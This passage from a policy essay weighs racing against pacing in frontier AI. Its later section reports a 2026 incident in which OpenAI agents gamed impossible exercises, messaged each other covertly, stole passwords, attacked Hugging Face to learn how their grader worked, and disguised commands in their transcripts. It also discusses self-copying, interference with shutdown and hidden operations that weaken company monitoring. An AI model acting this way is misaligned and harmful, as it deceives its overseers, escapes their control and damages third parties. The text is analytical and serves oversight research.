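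The administration's own documents suggest that regulation is only part of what slows the country down. In the *Action Plan*, the White House identified slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main bottleneck. It attributed this to complex regulation, distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital that cannot tell whether a model is safe will not buy it, and good rules could speed up that decision. The Pentagon has also struggled with its own procedures. Hegseth's strategy was its third for accelerating AI in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), and it ordered units to carry out a data-sharing goal set four years earlier.

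Supporters of acceleration can accept most of this, since the *Action Plan* calls for better evaluations and new technical standards. They object mainly to rules that make a company wait for permission. A duty to publish test results may take up some of a developer's staff time, while a licence that takes six months to obtain could use up the whole lead that Sacks described. The narrow lead is therefore a good argument against slow approval by one country alone, but it is an argument against reporting and audits only if these also cause long delays.

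### Could a country fall behind for good?

Supporters of acceleration say that losing the AI race to a rival country could not be undone, much as supporters of restraint say that a catastrophic AI could not be. Without this claim, the argument for acceleration would lose much of its urgency, because a country that could still catch up would have time to be careful.

Recursive self-improvement could make a rival's lead permanent. If AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best system also has the best researchers, and its lead could grow each month. Eventually it might be able to disarm its rivals. Aschenbrenner wrote that those who have superintelligence would hold "complete dominance over those who don't". The *Action Plan* describes a milder, economic version, in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem sets the world's technical standards. Foreign governments and companies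 would then build on that country's chips and models and find it expensive to switch.

Katzke and Futerman explain that a military lead can become permanent only if the new AI produces a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match gradual gains with projects of their own. The AI must also remove rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Espionage could also shorten the lead. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1945 and lost it in 1949, partly because Soviet spies had copied its work.

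That history may not reassure someone who expects AI to improve itself, because uranium plants cannot design better uranium plants. A state with only a one-year lead might also use it to do something its rivals could not reverse, such as destroying their weapons programmes. Permanent defeat is therefore possible, but it depends on a fast and uneven takeoff, which is also the scenario in which people would have the least time to notice that they were losing control of their own AI.

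### Comparing the two risks

Even someone who is very worried about AI can favour acceleration if they think American restraint would be more dangerous than American AI. In *America couldn't govern AI if it wanted to*, Laffin (2026) thinks that regulation would require a shared morality that the country has lost, and that the realistic course is to "beat China and pray that catastrophes are small".

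A simple calculation shows what would make that true. Let *p* be the chance that the United States builds superintelligence first, *a* the chance of disaster if it does, and *b* the chance of disaster if China does, whether China loses control of the system or uses it to dominate other countries. The total risk is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose that at full speed the United States has a 90 percent chance of finishing first, and that the risk is 20 percent if it does and 65 percent if it doesn't. The total risk is then 24.5 percent. Now suppose that it slows down alone, which halves the first of those risks to 10 percent. If its chance of finishing first falls to 60 percent, the total risk rises to 32 percent. If that chance falls only to 80 percent, the total drops to 21 percent. With these numbers, slowing down reduces the total risk as long as the United States keeps at least a 74 percent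 chance of finishing first.

These figures are invented, and a different guess about China would move the threshold. But they show that unilateral restraint does not always raise the total risk. It does so when it gives up much of the lead and makes American systems only a little safer. Hegseth assumes this is the case in his sentence about imperfect alignment. Six months earlier, the White House had written that the workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood", and that its unpredictability makes it hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a research programme on the problem, led by the Pentagon's research agency. The armed forces would have to give up some speed to wait for the results.

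The calculation also holds China's behaviour fixed, so racing changes only who finishes first. If an American race made China hurry or attack, racing would add to the risk it is supposed to reduce.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman base their objection on that possibility. They grant the two assumptions that they think an argument for racing needs: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They then ask what a rational Chinese government would do if it learned that the United States was about to succeed.

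China would see the American project as a threat to its survival, because the finished system could make its nuclear weapons useless. It could not wait until the system was complete, because by then it would have no deterrent left. It might therefore attack American data centres or chip factories first, by cyberattack or with conventional or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope that the war would stay limited. This danger would not arise if China did not understand what was at stake, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but that is probably impossible at such a scale. China might also hold back because it expected to win the race itself, but then the United States could not count on winning.

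Katzke and Futerman's second point is that a country could lose control of the AI it builds. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. They take no position on how likely that is, but they point out that a decisive advantage requires capabilities to rise very fast, which is also when loss of control is most likely in theory, and that a race gives engineers less time to prepare. Even if the country kept control of the AI, the few people who commanded it would have unprecedented power at home, which could end the liberal democracy that the project was meant to defend.

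They conclude that governments are in a trust dilemma. Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma each side would rather that nobody raced, and races only if it expects the other to. The usual rankings differ in the top two places:

| Outcome for the United States | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
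|---|---|---|
| Both countries hold back | Second best | Best |
| Only the United States races | Best | Second best |
| Both countries race | Third | Third |
| Only China races | Worst | Worst |

In a trust dilemma, a reliable way to check compliance could be enough to keep both sides from racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still be tempted to cheat, so an agreement would also need penalties.

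Holding back alone is the worst outcome in both columns. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore argues for an agreement, not for restraint by the United States alone. A defender of acceleration can accept the whole analysis and say that the United States has to keep going until such an agreement exists.

Katzke and Futerman think governments could verify compliance with an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy. That seemed more plausible in December 2024 than it does now. The leading AI companies sell their general-purpose models to the public, and Hegseth wants the same models on military networks a month after release, so an inspector would have trouble telling which training runs were civilian.

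The objection has less force against people who want only a general technological advantage over China, which Katzke and Futerman accept the United States can pursue without racing to superintelligence. But people who take this position must give up the claim that second place means permanent defeat. Racing for AI is extremely dangerous if the technology is decisive, whereas there is more time to make it safe if it is merely very useful. There is also an intermediate case, in which a state loses a war because its rival's advantage was large but not decisive.

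Even a false belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments might each think they would win a war. A government that feared a first strike might also hand launch decisions to a machine to respond in time. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system like this, known as "dead hand". Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that AI could also make war less likely, by helping to monitor arms agreements or by correcting leaders' misjudgements in a crisis. They give no probabilities for either effect.

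### Sacks's case against the companies

Sacks also objects to regulation for reasons unrelated to China. He thinks the danger is exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also suggested that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). However, a warning can be true whatever the motive behind it, and OpenAI had disclosed its agents' break-ins weeks before Coxon spoke out.

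Amodei had asked the government for a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that AI companies could coordinate on safety. Sacks replied that these companies *were* the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He told them to stop asking for a waiver "so you can form a cartel", in a post that Constantin quotes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). He wanted to rely on market pressure and product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, and opposed replacing liability with an approval process.

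Each company can slow down alone without asking anyone, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, so the companies had some reason to ask first. Liability makes companies careful about harms they could afford to pay for, but no court could collect full damages for a catastrophe that cost more than everything the company owns.

Sacks also accuses the leading companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors. Vance had made the same point in Paris, saying that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and inspections over billions in revenue that a start-up doesn't have. In December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sacks had called Amodei's later plan for legislation "regulatory capture", the term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. The worry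 is reasonable, and lawmakers can reduce it by exempting small developers. But Sacks himself calls the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it became one with very little regulation. Frontier training is so expensive that few companies could enter even without rules.

He is less opposed to regulation than these remarks suggest. In the interview reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026), he supported transparency standards and audits, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. When the companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House two weeks later, he said they were "accepting responsibility".

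Sacks's advice to the companies is hard to reconcile with his warning about China. If OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily slowed down for six months, Chinese developers would gain as much time as if a law had required it. He could answer that a company can resume work the day it sees a rival catching up, whereas an agency may take years to repeal a rule. That is a good reason to prefer a slowdown that is easy to end, but he would also be conceding that the United States could slow down for a while without losing the race.

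## The case for slowing down while keeping the lead

If the United States can slow down for a while without losing the AI race, it could use the time to make its systems safer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes this. He thinks companies now improve their models faster than they can learn to control them, but that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

Amodei calls slowing down while keeping the lead a middle way. He argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, and that building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can make the risk "very small" by how they train, test and guard their models. Much of his case depends on this belief, because extra time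 would help little if care could not reduce the risk.

### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code.

His second reason is the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that graded their performance. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that milder incidents have happened across the industry,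 including at Anthropic.

Neither reason existed in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause. Amodei objects to that request mainly because developers would not have known how to use the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models do show such faults, and researchers can learn from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers spend it on alignment.

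This explains why alignment researchers would have gained little from a pause in 2023, but governments could have used the time to start work on ways to check whether companies and countries keep an agreement, which the world still lacked three years later. Governments didn't start that work, partly because of politics. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it had been hard to persuade most policymakers and companies to accept anything but a laissez-faire approach. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had therefore concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on jobs, measures he admitted were "not enough".

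His argument also implies that the best time to slow down is after models become informative and before they become dangerous, because researchers can learn more from better models while those models can also do more harm. If Barnett is right that nobody can recognise the threshold in advance, nobody knows how long that period will last.

### The employees' letter

Amodei took the word "pacing" from *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), the statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies building frontier models. They included Amodei and people at smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines.

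OpenAI supported the letter as a company, saying that progress might at some point become so fast that the world would have to pace it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments should prepare early, because if they wait until they need to coordinate, they may be unable to or may have to use much worse methods.

The letter asked only for tools for slowing AI development, so people could sign it without agreeing on when to use them, which probably helps explain why so many did. Amodei's September essay was more controversial because he said it was time to use them.

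### The three-step plan

The first step in Amodei's plan is for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside experts, for example from the testing organisation METR, who would have much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step at once and has since begun working with such evaluators.

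In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, such as the antitrust waiver that Sacks opposes. In the third, the United States and other democracies would seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian governments while continuing to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Amodei does not insist that the steps happen in this order.

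Each step deals with a different obstacle. A company is more willing to slow down if it can be sure its competitors are doing the same, which embedded evaluators could confirm. If all American companies slow down together, none of them falls behind the others, but Chinese companies may catch up. Export controls are supposed to prevent that, so Amodei's plan for keeping the lead depends partly on slowing China down.

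### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei outlined federal legislation with five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they start to train it or to use it internally, and to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
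4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without any human intervention or understanding.
5. The government would pace the frontier itself.

For the speed limit, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei doesn't want to forbid AI companies from using their models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter data, as they have long done, and the wait allows for that.

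A simple calculation shows what a wait does. Suppose that a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, and that the company must wait *w* days before using it for research. Researchers carry on with the old model in the meantime and do work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new one. The wait therefore costs them

*w* − *w*/*s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

A 75-day wait sets research back 25 days if the new model is 1.5 times as fast, and 60 days if it is five times as fast. The rule thus has little effect while AI gives modest help and more effect as AI takes over the research, when people most need time to check it. However, a company might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as "significantly greater" capability.

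Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. To control the pace of frontier AI development, he would rather block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety than cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, prefers the cap. He thinks officials would inevitably make contested judgements about which models are safe enough, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. But he supports giving them the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own.

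Sacks wants to rely on liability. Amodei would keep liability, so a company that followed the new rules would still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. But Amodei says that liability alone cannot ensure safety, and Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees.

### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic will try a shorter version of the speed limit without waiting for a law. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company has also paused some model launches.

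Anthropic's most visible measure is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that it moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing the frontier.

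Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company was listed on the stock market, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

But in the AI Futures Project's model, delaying one training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks, so when the run starts in January, the company can use any better methods its researchers have found.

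The group expects more from waiting periods, because they recur with each new model:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are highly uncertain, and the second row generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement in a model. Even so, the delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. To gain that much time, an agency would have to make the wait much longer, or the government would have to slow the frontier by other means.

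The estimate of two to three days shows how little time one company can gain for everyone else. Anthropic could stop work altogether and its American competitors would still reach the same capabilities within a few months, if they are as close as Amodei says. A voluntary delay can still be worthwhile for the company's own models. For example, the company could use the time to improve security, which could prevent an irreversible theft of the weights. A delay also gives other companies and legislators a working example to copy. But if the estimate is roughly right, it is also hard to argue that Anthropic's delay gave China much of an advantage.

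### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposed a different way to pace AI in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026. In it, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that companies must continue to build smarter AI but should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

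Such limits need a measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Suppose that a text has *N* tokens (words or parts of words) and that the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. The model's loss is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*,

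and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so a lower number means a better model.

OpenAI published this measure for 13 of its models, tested on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. This fits Amodei's first reason for slowing down, although the data for the faster rate cover less than a year at one company.

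A limit on perplexity has an advantage over the caps on training compute that Barnett recommends. Better algorithms weaken a cap on compute but not a limit on perplexity, which applies to the trained model however little compute it used. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from someone at METR that makes a similar point. Developers can also track loss during training, so they could stop a run when it reached the limit.

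Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He welcomed work on shared measures, but in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) he raised three objections to using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because after pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning to teach the model skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Companies could easily game the measure. And a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which would make their models more capable without breaching the limit.

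The last objection may be the most serious. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, and OpenAI's agents had tried to hack their own grader, so a limit that encouraged more of this training could make such behaviour more common. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for these problems, because by Kaplan's account companies would combine loss with other measurements and pass a limit only when they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. But they would still have to agree on those measurements and decide how much better is enough. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

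### Too little, or too much

Some critics think this is far too weak. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström revised this to 85 and said the driver needs to stop. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the takeoff of recursive self-improvement and the critical point. Even if each 14-day wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

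Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's wider strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. He acknowledges that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks better practices don't justify speeding up the race.

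Supporters of acceleration make the opposite complaint. Trump and Sacks fear that rules would use up a lead that the country cannot afford to lose, and a law that applied to all American companies would cost more of it than Anthropic's delay does. Suppose that the United States leads by *L* months, that pacing delays it by *d* months, and that export controls and other measures delay China by *c* months over the same period. The remaining lead is then

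*L* + *c* − *d*.

Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. If Amodei got his extra year or two (*d* = 12 to 24 months), the United States would have to slow China by 3 to 18 months just to end up even.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress to pass three bills to help, including one on chip security. Whether this would be enough depends on the size of the lead, which is disputed.

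### When the middle position stops working

The same calculation shows when pacing is a real alternative to a halt or a race. If researchers need extra time *T* to make advanced AI acceptably safe, pacing can provide it without losing the lead only when *T* is less than *L* + *c*.

If *T* is much longer than that, someone who wants to make AI safe has to support a halt, or at least a long slowdown that China also accepts. Lifland thinks this is the case. He believes it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead. Amodei himself says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely.

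If the lead is nearly gone and export controls don't work, almost any slowdown long enough to help would let China overtake. Someone who thinks that is the worse outcome would have to support acceleration, though they could keep the evaluators and safety tests as long as these caused little delay. If safety work were already keeping up, *T* would be zero and there would also be no reason to slow down. Even with a large lead, the middle position could fail, because a company could build a dangerous model before the slowdown took effect.

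Since nobody knows *T*, governments also have to decide what to try first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His fallback is therefore close to Amodei's first choice. The United States could start work again after an unnecessary pause, though it would have used up some of its lead. If it tried pacing first and that proved too weak, it might not get the chance to try a pause.

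## Whether an AI system that is loose or widely copied can be stopped

An early pause is worthwhile only if waiting could make a later one impossible. That depends partly on whether people can withdraw an AI system once it is built. The answer differs for a model on its maker's servers, one that thousands of people have downloaded, a program that copies itself, and a technology that hospitals and armies rely on.

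### A model on its maker's servers

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable had been public for three days. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), reports that the government pointed to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards, but Anthropic thought the problem too minor to justify the order. The company then trained a classifier, a second model that screens requests, to block the method, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July.

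This was a complete recall, and central control let Anthropic repair the fault and restore the model. But the recall worked because the company obeyed the order, controlled its own computers, and kept the weights.

People may not use a stop switch even when one exists. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and got caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also had two language models classify some 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI, and kept 1,213 of them. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of those. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. These figures are rough,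 since incidents that somebody stops at once may never be reported. Perez also surveyed forty laws and other governance documents on AI and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven.

### Copies of the weights

An AI system becomes much harder to recall once someone outside the company has its weights. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open-weight models at around one terabyte. That much data fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a one-gigabit connection can send it in a little over two hours.

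Companies need tens of thousands of chips to train such a model because they have to finish an enormous amount of arithmetic in weeks or months. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, and running the model takes about two. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes as much arithmetic as generating 45 trillion tokens, or 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Generating a single answer requires little more than enough chips to hold the weights in memory. Six chips with 192 gigabytes each can hold a terabyte of weights, and an ordinary AI server has eight chips.

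A copy on one server can do much less than the same model in a large data centre, because the server can run far fewer agents at once. A government that controls the large data centres can therefore limit harm that requires many agents, such as attacks by thousands of them, even if it never finds every copy. Controlling them gives much less protection from harm that requires only one good answer, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

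Even a developer that wants to destroy its own model has many copies to find. During training, groups of chips work on separate copies of the weights at the same time. Hardware often fails, so engineers regularly save the state of the run as a checkpoint they can restart from. Each checkpoint is itself a model, and the late ones are nearly as capable as the finished product. Staff may make more copies for testing and backup.

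A developer cannot prove to anyone else that it has destroyed every copy of a model's weights. Inspectors can watch a technician wipe a drive, but they cannot check a drive they do not know exists. Barnett finds even tamper-proof logs of the whole training run insufficient, because someone might still extract the weights through side-channel attacks, which infer data from signals such as a chip's power use. The developer could do this more easily than any outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The problem matters most between rival states, because each would suspect the other of keeping a copy. A domestic regulator may accept weaker proof, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it ordered Everalbum to delete its models.

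Publishing a model's weights is the clearest irreversible act in AI development. The developer can take down the download page but cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or reliably fix them. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could have offered users the new classifier, but anyone who wanted the dangerous answers could have left it out. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests. Supporters of open release see this irreversibility as a benefit because no company or government can take the model away from a researcher who depends on it.

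Publication makes a model permanently available, but the harm it can do may shrink over time. The published weights do not improve by themselves, while defenders get newer models. Those newer models help against attacks on software, since defenders can use them to find and repair the flaws that an old model would exploit. They help much less against biological weapons, because nobody can repair the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way.

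### Could people forget how to build AI?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, questions the common claim that a technology cannot be uninvented. They interviewed American weapons designers and studied how other countries had built the bomb. They argued that much of a designer's knowledge is tacit, meaning that designers acquire it by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results, and cannot write all of it down. Countries that understood the physics still had to work out a great deal for themselves, even when they had information from inside the American programme.

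If states stopped designing nuclear weapons for long enough, the people who knew how to design them would retire and die. A later government would have to reinvent the bomb using documents, without experienced designers to consult. MacKenzie and Spinardi claimed only that this would be slower and harder than copying, not that it would be impossible.

This argument does not apply to existing AI models, because their weights can be copied exactly. Unlike a warhead blueprint, which leaves out what its designers could not put into words, a weights file contains everything the model learned. Someone with ordinary computing skills can run it without knowing how the model was trained. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) makes a similar but broader argument that nuclear energy and heavy industry spread slowly because they needed physical plants and specialised staff, while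 people can copy an improvement in AI at little cost. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how fast AI spreads.

The argument about tacit knowledge still applies to building better models and making chips. Engineers at a leading AI company know many things about keeping a large training run stable that they have never published. Chip factories depend on even more experience, and Barnett notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. If the world stopped making advanced chips, it would keep its weights files but slowly lose the machines that run them. However, the chips already in use would last for years, and few governments would accept losing everything else that chips do.

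AI systems that do AI research could weaken even this part of the argument. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied learned from older colleagues who would eventually retire. If a model could train other models, people could keep learning from it as long as someone kept the file and a machine to run it.

### How the Hugging Face break-in ended

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the best-documented case of people trying to stop AI agents that were acting against their maker's wishes. Staff from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The designers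 of the exercises estimated that 30 to 40 percent were unintentionally impossible to solve in the required way.

Agents given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it in less than a week. They divided up the work, shared stolen passwords and appointed coordinators. Some risked failing their own exercise by taking part in experiments, because the results would help the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

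The agents were apparently trying to get a high score. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the prescribed method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

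Wijk and colleagues cover the period up to 13 July, and OpenAI's technical report covers the weeks that followed:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing the software store. They advise that the exercises need not stop. |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the store, replaces it and resumes the exercises. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
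| 11 July | Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face. |
| 12 July | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. It ends the exercises. |
| 23 July | OpenAI has shut down the family of research models behind most of the attack and locked their weights. |
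| 29 July | OpenAI finds another checkpoint from the same family and shuts it down. |

Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, though nobody had decided to end the attack. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process they could not identify probably killed the agents, because the agents all stopped together and had not discussed running out of time. Hugging Face defended itself without knowing who was attacking, and OpenAI recognised its own agents a week later.

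After that, OpenAI had little trouble switching the models off. It stopped all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives, moved the checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the copies it could find elsewhere. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model. The models were running on OpenAI's own machines, so the incident is poor evidence about whether an escaped model could be recalled. Even so, the company overlooked a checkpoint in one of its own systems for six days.

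The incident is better evidence about whether people notice a problem in time. OpenAI could have ended the exercises on 27 June, and it acknowledges in its report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, the incident responders did not realise that agents were communicating, or why that mattered. Like Wiener's bottle manufacturer, OpenAI had an off switch but lacked the information to know when to use it.

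Stopping one group of agents did not remove the keys and code they had left behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found these and used them to regain administrator access to the store. The records were also unreliable, because agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious tests. There was so much material that the investigators relied on AI agents to read it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

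Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, in her personal view, frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within six months. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models as the company trained them. If so, even a model on its maker's servers might be hard to recall, because the maker would no longer fully control them.

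Cotra accepts that the July agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky". Her forecast also extrapolates from an exercise in which OpenAI had turned off some safeguards, and the company says the guardrails in its products would have detected the attack. But AI companies have to train and test models before release, often with fewer safeguards than customers get, so models can be more dangerous inside a company than in its products.

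### A system that spreads by itself

An escaped AI system might be able to obtain computing power, copy its weights to new machines and respond to attempts to shut it down. In controlled tests, models have completed many of the separate steps needed to copy themselves, and some have interfered with their own shutdown. However, the tests gave them access and conditions that an escaped model might not have.

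An escaped AI system would still depend on people, which is a strong reason to doubt that it would be unstoppable today. Each copy would need a server with enough memory, a supply of electricity and someone to replace broken parts. A cloud company that noticed a stolen account could close it. AI systems cannot yet run power stations and chip factories without human workers, so one that destroyed the society around it would soon stop running.

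However, it gives people time, not a way to stop the system. A system could rent servers with stolen or earned money, and its work might look like any other customer's. People would have to identify it or shut down many unrelated machines along with it. They might also disagree about whether it was dangerous enough to justify shutting those machines down.

#### What the computability proof rules out

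Some people cite a mathematical proof that nobody could reliably recognise a dangerous system. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published it in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there were a test that could examine any program and its input and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
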